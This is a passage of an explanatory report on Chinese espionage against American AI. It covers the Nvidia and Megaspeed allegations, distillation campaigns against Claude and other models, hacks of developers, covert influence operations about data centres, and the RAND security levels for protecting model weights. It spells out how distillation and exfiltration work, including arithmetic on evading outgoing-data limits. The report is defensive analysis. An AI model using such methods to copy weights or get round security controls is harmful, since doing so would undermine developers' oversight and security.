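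The Chinese embassy in Washington called the claims "groundless smears and slanders", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang may have been the target of a spy*. Jensen Huang acknowledged a personal relationship that he had not reported to Nvidia's board. He told the Senate Banking Committee in writing on 3 December that he had never given Alice Huang sensitive or confidential information (Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*), and said he had not believed she was a spy.

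The US government has not taken a public position on whether she was one. Attorney General Todd Blanche said in November that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion and the FBI was looking into the reports, according to *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026) in the Chinese state paper Global Times. This doesn't necessarily contradict the anonymous officials, because an intelligence agency can reach a judgement on evidence that a prosecutor could never use in court. But nobody outside the government can check that evidence.

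It is also unclear what China would have gained. Nvidia's board said on 8 November that it had no reason to believe anyone had compromised the company's secrets, but it had only just opened its inquiry. Nvidia's lobbying for sales to China does not prove that Alice Huang influenced the company, since it stood to earn billions of dollars from them anyway. Better evidence would be that Jensen Huang changed his position after speaking to her, or that a detail about a future chip reached Beijing.

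One piece of testimony does bear on the alleged plan. According to Representative Gregory Meeks, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told House members that Alice Huang had asked Jensen Huang for a job handling Nvidia's government relations in China (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026). The job would have made an executive at an Nvidia customer into an Nvidia insider, but many people in the industry would want it for ordinary reasons.

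American agencies sometimes warn people that foreign spies are targeting them, but Jensen Huang says he got no warning. Trump had reportedly known about the intelligence for a year. Officials might have delayed a warning to avoid alerting Alice Huang that she was under surveillance, but that doesn't easily explain why they would let a year pass while Jensen Huang went on advising the president on chips.

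### The stalled Megaspeed inquiry

The spying allegation would matter less if Megaspeed had not bought so much. It bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, and Commerce Department investigators suspected that some were going to China. Later they lost the case to the Justice Department. This is the reported sequence:

| Date | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an inquiry into Megaspeed | Commerce and Justice, jointly |
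| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for its sales records | Commerce and Justice, jointly |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; investigators inspect the company and interview Alice Huang | Commerce and Justice, jointly |
| August 2025 | Teter contacts the investigators and says that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler allowed it; they decline to meet him | An unnamed Commerce official |
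| Later in 2025 | Commerce pauses its work at the Justice Department's request | Unnamed sources |
| 17 November 2026 | The departments confirm that Justice is leading a criminal investigation | Commerce and Justice, jointly |

The joint statement appears in Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?*, and the anonymous claims appear in Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

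House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia interfered with the US investigation of Megaspeed. Nvidia says it routinely consults officials, Megaspeed says it obeys export law, and Commerce says it acts "strictly by the book", according to Hindustan Times' *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation*. Kessler reportedly used the same phrase to his staff in August 2025, within hours after they forwarded him Teter's emails.

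The pause may be innocent, since prosecutors often ask a regulator to stand aside so that they don't both question the same witnesses, and a criminal case is a bigger threat to Megaspeed than a Commerce penalty. But the Justice Department has announced no charges in the year or more since it took over, and Singapore complained that it got little help from Washington. When reporters asked Trump about his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, he said, "He might have delayed it." Lutnick's family business, Cantor Fitzgerald, held about $310 million of Nvidia shares in March 2026, and a separate House inquiry is looking at whether that mattered. The most useful evidence would be the Justice Department's original request, with its date and a record of who had spoken to Nvidia beforehand.

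Nvidia's account has shifted. In October its spokesman said that Megaspeed was like any other regional customer and that the company had debunked the smuggling claims. Yet Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed more than a year earlier. According to Associated Press' *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026), Jensen Huang told senators in December that Nvidia had no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating. He said that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's checks, and that Nvidia came to suspect it was hiding some of the boxed computers. He acknowledged that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China.

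Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Set For Fifth Day Lower*, but he was back in the job by 1 December, when House members questioned him about whether China had influenced him. The White House helped him return. Trump phoned him twice between his resignation and the hearing, and *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance offered to have officials give Nvidia's board assurances about his return.

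Nvidia has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and set up a board committee on national security. Senators of both parties remain unconvinced. The banking committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he doesn't appear on 17 December, and some of its members also want to question Nvidia's directors.

### Are there spies at OpenAI and Anthropic?

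Jacob Coxon, a former researcher, has said he is 90 percent sure that China has spies at OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither of the cases above confirms this, since Ding worked at Google and Alice Huang worked for a customer of a chip company. Coxon's estimate would be much stronger if it were based on first-hand knowledge of a suspicious colleague or an FBI warning than if it were based on a general argument that the companies are worth spying on, which applies to every valuable technology company.

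Coxon's claim is weaker than it sounds, and so easier to believe, because it could be true even if almost everyone at an AI company is loyal. If the company has 5,000 employees and each independently has a one in 2,000 chance of secretly working for China, the chance that it has at least one spy is about 92 percent.

It also depends on what counts as a spy. An officer of the Ministry of State Security with access to model weights would be a disaster for OpenAI. An engineer who sometimes tells an old classmate what his team is working on is a much smaller problem, but probably far more common. The lack of a public case at either company isn't very reassuring, because Google overlooked Ding for so long, but it doesn't support Coxon's claim either.

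### The cost of suspecting everyone

American AI depends heavily on people from China. MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, looked at who wrote the papers at a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that 38 percent of the top researchers at American institutions came from China, slightly more than came from the United States. The figure is only a rough guide to today's laboratories because it is four years old and MacroPolo judged origin by where people took their first degree.

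Suppose that 1,000 of the 5,000 employees in the hypothetical company above were born in China, and that the two or three expected spies were all among them. If the company treated all 1,000 as suspects, it would be wrong about more than 99 percent of them, and some of its best researchers would leave.

The Justice Department's China Initiative, which began in 2018, led to a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin, and rights groups criticised it. Several cases concerned undisclosed ties to Chinese institutions and involved no stolen secrets. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT a few months later. The Biden administration ended the programme in 2022 but said it would keep pursuing Chinese economic espionage. At Ding's trial, the prosecutor told the jury, "It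 is not a crime to want to help China succeed."

Driving skilled people out of the United States can also give China the expertise that its talent programmes pay to attract. Qian Xuesen, an American-trained aerospace engineer, came under suspicion during the anti-communist panic, left the United States in the 1950s and helped China develop its first satellite and first intercontinental missile. One of Ding's employees mentioned Qian's hardships in a 2023 WeChat chat, and Ding asked to change the subject.

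Ding's conduct gave Google better grounds for suspicion than his birthplace did, and it would have been suspicious in an employee born anywhere. He had an undisclosed second job, an intern was scanning his badge while his laptop was in another country, and he was uploading thousands of pages to a personal account.

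## Attacks from outside: copying models, hacking and covert campaigns

Ding needed a job at Google to reach its files, but other attacks come from outside the company. A foreign company can copy some of what an American model does by opening accounts and asking it questions. Hackers can break into a developer's network, and covert campaigners can try to turn the public against a company or the data centres it needs.

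### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model on the answers of another. Suppose a Chinese developer wants its model to get better at fixing software. Its engineers write 100,000 programming problems, send them to Claude and save the answers. They discard the answers that don't work and train their own model on the rest, adjusting its weights until it produces similar solutions. They can also have Claude grade their model's own attempts at the problems, and reward the model during training for attempts that score well.

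Distillation is an ordinary technique. Helen Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, points out that Google makes its small, fast Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones. Toner runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

The new model gets better at the kinds of task the questions covered, and learns some of the original's reasoning if the answers include it. It doesn't receive the original's weights, so the rival still needs its own base model, chips and engineers. Toner says a developer can use distillation to speed up or skip parts of training, but not to steal a model wholesale. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote in April 2026 that the copies don't match the originals' full abilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale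 espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

Safeguards often don't carry over to a copied model, as OpenAI has warned Congress. If a model is trained only on Claude's programming answers, its training data includes no examples of Claude refusing to help with a biological weapon, so the training does little to teach it to refuse.

### Who has accused whom

OpenAI sent a House committee a memo about DeepSeek in February 2026 (Taipei Times, 2026). Later that month, Anthropic named three Chinese developers in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In June, it accused Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities, in a letter to two senators that Reuters saw (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). The NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory in September.

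| Date in 2026 | Accuser | Accused | Alleged scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | OpenAI | DeepSeek | No count reported |
| 23 February | Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| 23 February | Anthropic | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| 23 February | Anthropic | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| 10 June | Anthropic | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks |
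| 8 September | NSA, CISA and FBI | All four, plus StepFun and Z.AI | Billions of tokens since late 2024 |

These counts don't show how much the Chinese companies gained. If the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February averaged 1,000 words each, they would total 16 billion words, while developers train frontier models on several trillion. But a model can learn far more from a worked solution to a hard problem than from a typical web page of the same length.

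Anthropic says it traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It says it detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and that when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic has published only a summary of this evidence, and it has an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with these companies and cites distillation as a reason to keep restricting chip sales to China. But OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity on their own services.

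The September advisory makes stronger claims than the companies did. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies wrote that distillation is the core of how the Chinese companies develop AI, "not merely a supplement", and that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training costs left out the cost of the data it acquired through distillation. Toner had told the Senate in April that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up. The agencies may know more than she did, but they have not published a measurement that would settle the question.

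Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows why it is hard to judge how much distillation helps. Moonshot released the model on 16 July, and Kratsios soon accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable to make it. CyberScoop noted at the time that he gave no details of how the government knew. The agencies later repeated the charge and listed 18 American models that Moonshot had allegedly used, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. Because of Lutnick's export order, Fable 5 had been on public sale for less than three weeks in total before K3 came out. That is very little time to build one of the world's largest open models, but it could be enough to improve one that was nearly finished. Moonshot might therefore have used Fable and still owe most of K3 to its own work or to older American models.

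### What China says

In its reply to the Moonshot accusation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce also pointed to the short gap between American and Chinese releases. It said the accusation lacked evidence and that American companies distil Chinese models too. After the advisory, the ministry repeated both arguments in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). It also called distillation a neutral and common technique, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext for action against Chinese companies.

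DeepSeek has said that it trained its V3 model on data gathered from the web and did not intentionally use synthetic data from OpenAI, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*. This denial doesn't rule out unintentional use, since the web contains plenty of text that people generated with ChatGPT. It also doesn't address Anthropic's claim about Claude.

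The charge of double standards is only partly fair. Chinese developers publish many of their models for others to use, whereas Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. The charge is stronger when it concerns training data, because authors, artists and news organisations are suing American developers for training on their work without permission. That makes it a little awkward for those developers to complain that somebody learned from their output, but it doesn't excuse opening accounts under false names.

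### Broken contracts, stolen secrets and orders from Beijing

Breach of contract is the best-supported accusation. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all concluded that the Chinese companies had broken their terms of service, and the three agencies agreed. Most of the evidence comes from the US companies' own records, which outsiders can't inspect.

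Whether distillation is trade-secret theft is much less certain, because the answers Claude gives customers are hardly secret in the usual sense. Toner thinks distillation could count as theft if it let a rival recreate a developer's training data by improper means. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* calls the legal question novel and suggests that charges of unauthorised computer access might fit better, because the distillers used fraudulent accounts. The article's doubts are worth taking seriously because it argues for sanctions against the Chinese companies, up to cutting them off from the American financial system.

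Nobody has publicly shown that the Chinese state directed the campaigns. The agencies wrote only that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", and CyberScoop describes the practice as tacitly encouraged but not directed. Headlines saying that "China" is stealing American models don't distinguish between the companies and the state. Beijing can benefit without giving orders, and Just Security cites research that found dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models.

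Distillation makes an American developer's decision to withhold a model less effective, because a rival may soon offer something similar with fewer safeguards.

It also gives Washington another way to influence the developers. The agencies advised them to share intelligence with the government and with one another, and to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling those users. The Next Web objects that if a company wrongly suspected an ordinary customer, that customer would get worse answers and have no way to know.

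Washington has been less firm with the accused companies. Freifeld reported in June that the Commerce Department had held off putting DeepSeek on its trade blacklist to avoid worsening relations with Beijing. The department restricted Anthropic's models that same month, two days after Anthropic sent its letter about Alibaba.

### Break-ins at AI developers

The Washington Examiner described Kratsios's memo as a warning that foreigners were "cracking into" American networks. This confuses distillation with hacking. Distillers use a service the company sells, even if they lie about who they are, while hackers try to get files it never meant to share.

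In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal forum and took information about how the company develops its technology. The New York Times made the breach public in July 2024. Toner classes the stolen information as algorithmic secrets, meaning the private ideas and methods behind a model. Such a secret may be only a sentence long, so a forum where researchers discuss their work is a good place to find one. Toner does not attribute the breach to any state.

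Suppliers can be targets too. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which provides training data to leading American developers. Toner thinks much of it could help to train advanced models. She estimates that a leading model's weights also take up several terabytes, so their size alone would not protect them from theft. Anthropic was also investigating claims of unauthorised access to its Mythos model, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. Even if someone did use the restricted model, they would not necessarily have copied its weights.

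As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. Toner's examples of known thefts include algorithmic secrets, training data and Ding's files on Google's chips, but no weights. This is only mildly reassuring, because a company may not notice a theft that leaves the original file in place, and may prefer to keep quiet if it does.

### Fake Americans on data centres

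A foreign state can also put pressure on a developer through the public. Developers need data centres to train and run models, and local opposition can delay or block them.

In June 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), one group, which it named "Data Center Bandwagon", posed as Americans and had ChatGPT write comments and draw comic strips that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. Accounts that were likely fake posted these on X next to links to real news stories. OpenAI believes the operators worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial-level governments as clients.

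The other group, "Tech and Tariffs", produced cartoons attacking American trade and technology policy. Its operators specified that the cartoons should show Trump but not Xi Jinping. The operators used terms typical of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish who employed the operators. OpenAI also linked the group to X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised.

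Hardly anyone seems to have noticed the activity, and most of the posts got little or no visible engagement. OpenAI rated it Category One, the lowest level of the Breakout Scale, which means it stayed on one platform and did not spread beyond its own accounts.

OpenAI could read the operators' prompts, so it had direct evidence of what they were trying to do. But it was also one of their targets and has a commercial interest in building data centres, which might tempt it to exaggerate the threat. Its finding that the campaigns failed is easier to believe because it goes against that interest. FDD's *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), from a hawkish Washington think tank, goes further than OpenAI's evidence in saying the operators worked "on behalf of Beijing". OpenAI traced one group only to a contractor for provincial governments and could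 not identify the other's employer.

The campaigns may matter more as a sign of what Chinese operators want. OpenAI compares them with a 2022 campaign in which fake accounts attacked Lynas, an Australian rare-earths company, over a processing plant it planned in Texas. Rare earths were then a priority in China's five-year plan, as AI is now.

### Does foreign money drive the opposition to AI?

A few weeks before OpenAI's report, the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, made a much bigger claim. Its paper *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) blames Chinese and Russian state media, a network of American non-profits funded by Neville Roy Singham, and foreign billionaires.

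The claim about state media is true but modest. Chinese state outlets ran stories under their own names saying that data centres raise American electricity bills, and American newspapers had reported the same problem.

Singham, an American businessman living in Shanghai, is the most plausible link to Beijing. He gave about $278 million to six American non-profits between 2017 and 2023, according to a Fox News review that the institute cites. The New York Times found in 2023 that his network promoted Chinese government positions. CodePink, an anti-war group that gets part of its budget from the network, campaigns openly against data centres. But the work the institute quotes from Singham's think tank is mostly about chip export controls.

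The institute also overstates one piece of evidence against him. It concludes that payments to a related network in India were "judicially identified" as Chinese government money, but it relies on a police charge sheet, which is an accusation, not a court finding. The institute acknowledges that the United States has not charged any group in the network with failing to register as a foreign agent.

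The money from billionaires has even less to do with China. The institute's main examples are the Swiss businessman Hansjörg Wyss and the Oak Foundation, which a British billionaire founded. Its figure of more than $2 billion covers foreign-linked charities' support for American advocacy groups in general. It cites $39 million, about 2 percent as much, for twelve groups that actively oppose data centres.

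The institute also finds it suspicious that Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt new data centres 107 days after more than 230 organisations signed a letter asking for a halt. But politicians often act on such letters, and three and a half months is not especially fast. The institute leaves open whether the Chinese outlets, Singham's network and the billionaires coordinate.

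The institute's follow-up, *Anatomy of a Psy-op*, counts 21 campaigns against data centres in 14 states and about $23.6 billion in stalled investment. These figures may show that the opposition is effective, but they don't show that foreigners caused it. A project can also stall because local residents oppose it and the council refuses a permit.

The institute has a stake in this debate. It promotes Bitcoin, which also depends on large computing sites, and it has argued for two years for more American computing infrastructure. Sam Lyman, who wrote the report, was public policy director at Riot Platforms, a digital assets and AI infrastructure company, and later wrote speeches for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He is hardly a neutral judge of people who oppose data centres, though none of this makes his evidence false.

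Others have looked for a large foreign campaign and not found one. *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* reports that Graphika, a social media analysis company, tracked opposition to data centres for a year and had not seen evidence of organised or large-scale influence. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) called the evidence for a coordinated Chinese campaign thin. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) did find pages run from Bangladesh that repeatedly warn residents of American states about data centres. Their operators may only want clicks, and their location doesn't connect them to China.

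Posts that almost nobody read also can't easily explain public opinion. Virginia has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, and by the institute's own account, support there for building new ones fell from 69 percent in 2023 to 35 percent in April 2026. Residents can see the buildings and their own electricity bills.

Claims of foreign influence can unfairly discredit these people. Kevin O'Leary, an investor developing a huge data centre in Utah, used a graphic from the institute's report in a video claiming that foreign influence was fueling opposition to his project. Five local residents are suing because they say nobody properly consulted them about it. They can't prove that no Chinese account shared their complaint, but its merits don't depend on that, because it is about a planning process in their own county.

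Lyman accepts that communities have legitimate concerns about water, energy costs and the power grid. He wants Congress to require advocacy groups to disclose their foreign funding, which would be a reasonable way to test his claims. Applying the same standard to AI companies would be awkward for them, because MGX's stake in Anthropic alone is worth about ten times the $2 billion that concerns him.

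## How AI companies protect their models from state spies

AI developers have a lot of control over who can reach their model weights. Most discussion of how well they protect the weights uses a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. For *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. It sorted attackers into five classes and defined a security level, SL1 to SL5, for holding off each class.

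RAND concentrated on weights because stealing them spares a thief the cost of training a model, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4. By contrast, RAND estimated that generating a thousand tokens with such a model cost less than half a cent. A thief would also need to know the model's architecture, but might be able to work that out from the weights.

### RAND's five levels

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it demands |
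|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try every target they can find | Ordinary good practice, such as multifactor login and regular updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, logs of sensitive access, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few copies of the weights, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
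| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, integrity tests for staff, vetting of investors, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, extremely reliable hardware suppliers, eight layers |

Each level includes everything below it. SL4 and SL5 differ in how much effort a state makes, so the same intelligence service can appear in both rows. It might run more than a hundred standard operations (SL4) a year and only a handful of top-priority ones (SL5). *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares a top-priority operation to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

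RAND lists 38 kinds of attack in nine categories. Four categories cover conventional hacking, such as running malicious code or stealing passwords. The other five are eavesdropping, physical break-ins, attacks through suppliers, attacks specific to AI, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planting a job candidate. Some of the tools are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Eight of the 38 attacks are probably feasible only for states.

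A company can't make up for weakness in one category with strength in another. Excellent encryption won't help if an engineer has left a second copy of the weights on a poorly protected server.

RAND mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state working in secret. It warns that weights are much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services use state power against companies on their own soil. RAND's security levels also don't protect against a legal order like the one Lutnick sent Anthropic.

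The experts mostly agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

### Where developers stand

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit group that works with developers and security experts. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, one of its co-leaders guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts them at roughly SL3, with a few SL4 measures in place at Anthropic.

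Neither estimate comes with evidence that readers can check. If the estimates are right, developers have no reliable protection even against a routine operation by a leading intelligence service.

Anthropic's recent lapses don't suggest that the estimates are too low. In March 2026 a badly configured website system revealed Mythos Preview before its announcement, and the company accidentally published the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. In April an outsider told Anthropic that contractors at its data-labelling suppliers had used a flaw to get into models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. The contractors had far fewer resources than a state, and the route had been open for weeks. Anthropic closed it the same day and found that nobody had taken model weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters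 off*.

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that some of the necessary measures might take five years to develop. The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Its first draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, therefore concentrates on what takes longest, such as buildings and chips. According to War on the Rocks (2025), the work is urgent because secure data centres take years to build, while models improve within months.

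Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, though that doesn't mean they endorse it or that their companies will adopt it. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, proposes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the United States make SL5 a national project.

### What each measure stops

A foreign intelligence service can bribe, threaten or hack anyone with access to a model's weights, so the simplest protection is to give fewer people access. Most researchers need to use a model but don't need to copy its weights, so a developer can give them software that runs their experiments and returns only the results. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought a cut that deep was unnecessary or unworkable.

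Physical security keys stop attackers who steal passwords. An employee who falls for a fake login page may type in both a password and a code from a phone, and the attacker can use them immediately on the real site. A security key responds only to the real site, so a password stolen through a fake page isn't enough to log in.

Two-person approval protects against a single corrupt employee or stolen account. At Anthropic, anyone who needs access to model weights has to use a physical key, give a reason and get temporary permission from a second person. This protection fails if the two people work together, or if the second approves requests without reading them.

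Confidential computing protects weights from whoever runs the machine. A company can encrypt weights on a disk or in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt them in memory to use them, where a hacker or administrator who controls the computer can read them. With confidential computing, the chip receives the key only after proving that it is running approved software, and it decrypts the weights in a part of memory that the rest of the computer can't read. RAND's experts strongly favoured this, but the hardware still has gaps. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for some of the protection, and that the makers of commercial chips don't promise that their chips will resist physical attacks.

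An isolated, or air-gapped, network has no connection to the outside world, so a hacker in another country can't reach it over the internet. The draft SL5 standard puts all development of the most sensitive models on such a network, with a smaller "weight enclave" inside it for the machines that handle the weights. It also bans cameras, microphones and wireless devices from the secure areas. Spies have still crossed such gaps, for example with infected USB sticks, and an employee can also carry data out.

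Compartmented projects limit what one employee can reveal. They matter most for research ideas, which a person can memorise and take out without triggering any control on file transfers. If only 30 people know how a new training method works, a spy elsewhere in the company has to recruit one of them or move to their project.

Background checks can catch a job candidate planted by a foreign intelligence service. The draft SL5 standard has five tiers of vetting, from basic checks to interviews with the employee and their referees. Thiergart and colleagues call this the closest a private company can get to a government security clearance, and they aren't sure it is enough. Checks at hiring would have missed Linwei Ding, who started copying Google's files about three years after he joined.

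Monitoring is more likely to catch someone like Ding, who was hired honestly and changed later. One easy method is to leave fake model weights on the network. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open them, so any attempt is a strong sign of trouble. Anthropic (2026) plans much broader monitoring, which its Frontier Safety Roadmap calls "eyes on everything". By January 2027, it wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by employees and by its own models. Those records could help investigators a great deal, but spies would also have a strong reason to target them.

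### How long a terabyte takes to leave

Limits on outgoing data work because models are large. A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A thief could copy it in 80 seconds over a link that carries 100 gigabits a second. If the hardware limits outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a day, copying the model takes 100 days. That gives the company time to notice the theft, and it may have built a better model by the time the thief finishes.

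A thief can cut the theft to 50 days by storing each parameter in half a byte, which makes the copy slightly worse. If the company keeps the weights at two sites with separate limits, the thief could take half from each and finish in 25 days.

A low limit on outgoing data is much harder to set when the model serves customers. If the model writes a trillion tokens a day for them, at about four bytes per token, it sends out 4 terabytes of text, four times the size of the model itself. A limit of 10 gigabytes a day would block more than 99 percent of those answers, but a limit of 4 terabytes, enough to let them all through, would also let a spy copy out the weights in six hours.

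The company could spread its customers over 100 sites and let each site send 40 gigabytes a day. Every site would still hold a full copy of the weights, but a thief who used a site's whole allowance would need 25 days to steal them and would cut off the site's customers, which somebody would notice. A thief who used only a tenth of the allowance would need 250 days. The limit still helps a company with many customers, but less so as each site has to send more text.

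RAND's experts argued heatedly about limiting how much data can leave the enclave. Some called it extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Both could be right about different models. Thiergart and colleagues consider a company whose best model mostly does internal research. Such a model might need to send out only short results, and the company could remove its long written reasoning before anything leaves the enclave. The same limit would be useless on a popular chatbot, because it produces more data every day than its weights contain.

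Limiting how much data can leave a company's network also does not stop a thief from carrying out a disk with the model on it, or a rival from training its own model on the answers the original normally gives users.

### What the companies have promised

Anthropic has published the most detail. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which are not the same as RAND's SL3. Its policy required them for any model that could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it couldn't rule it out. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls, including two-person approval, a block on unapproved software on staff devices, and early limits on outgoing data.

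Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers attacks by criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, and untargeted attacks by states. It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with similar resources, and "sophisticated" insiders, meaning anyone who has access to the systems that process model weights, or can request it. The only insiders the previous version of the policy explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic widened the exclusion on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, and Anthropic (2026) lists the change as a minor revision.

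Anthropic excluded the strongest attackers from those its ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop because it judged that the model would not add much to their ability to do harm. That is reasonable for biological weapons, since a major state doesn't need Claude to make one, but much less reasonable if the worry is that China could steal a leading American model. The standard isn't meant to stop an intelligence service that targets Anthropic, or a researcher that service recruits there.

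In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, published in November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking even this limited promise to protect its weights from corporate espionage teams. The weights sit in data centres that belong to other companies, so their security depends on those companies. Habryka doubts that Anthropic could resist an espionage team at one of these suppliers. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including code review by several people and protection against insiders. Whether that is enough depends on how well Amazon and Google enforce those controls on their own staff, which the public can't see.

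Anthropic rewrote its safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in February, and the latest revision took effect in May. The policy relies on a roadmap of goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic promises to keep its protections at least as rigorous as they are today, but says it can't guarantee how well they will work against future attackers. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models are left.

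In a May 2026 update to its roadmap, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built test environments to measure how much isolation would slow its staff, and it planned to run some models in isolation soon, but it had not put much work into the corresponding physical security. Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of weights, which could reveal that a spy had altered a model.

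On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to harden security around the model's weights and improve its alignment, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January, WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported.

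It makes sense to do security work before training starts, because training produces valuable weights long before the model is finished. Six weeks is long enough to tighten software security and move weights onto fewer machines, but far too short to build an SL5 data centre.

OpenAI tightened its security in 2025, after DeepSeek's success. In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had restricted sensitive projects to staff with specific permission, kept some of its technology on computers without internet access, and put fingerprint scanners on some rooms. It also blocked outside connections unless someone had approved them. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, employees had to check that a colleague was part of the project before discussing it in a shared office.

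OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, requires extra security during development for any model that reaches its "Critical" threshold, even if the company never releases it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* welcomes this but finds the details vague or missing. It also points out that a company may never test some of its internal models, such as research versions without safeguards, and so may not know that one has crossed the threshold.

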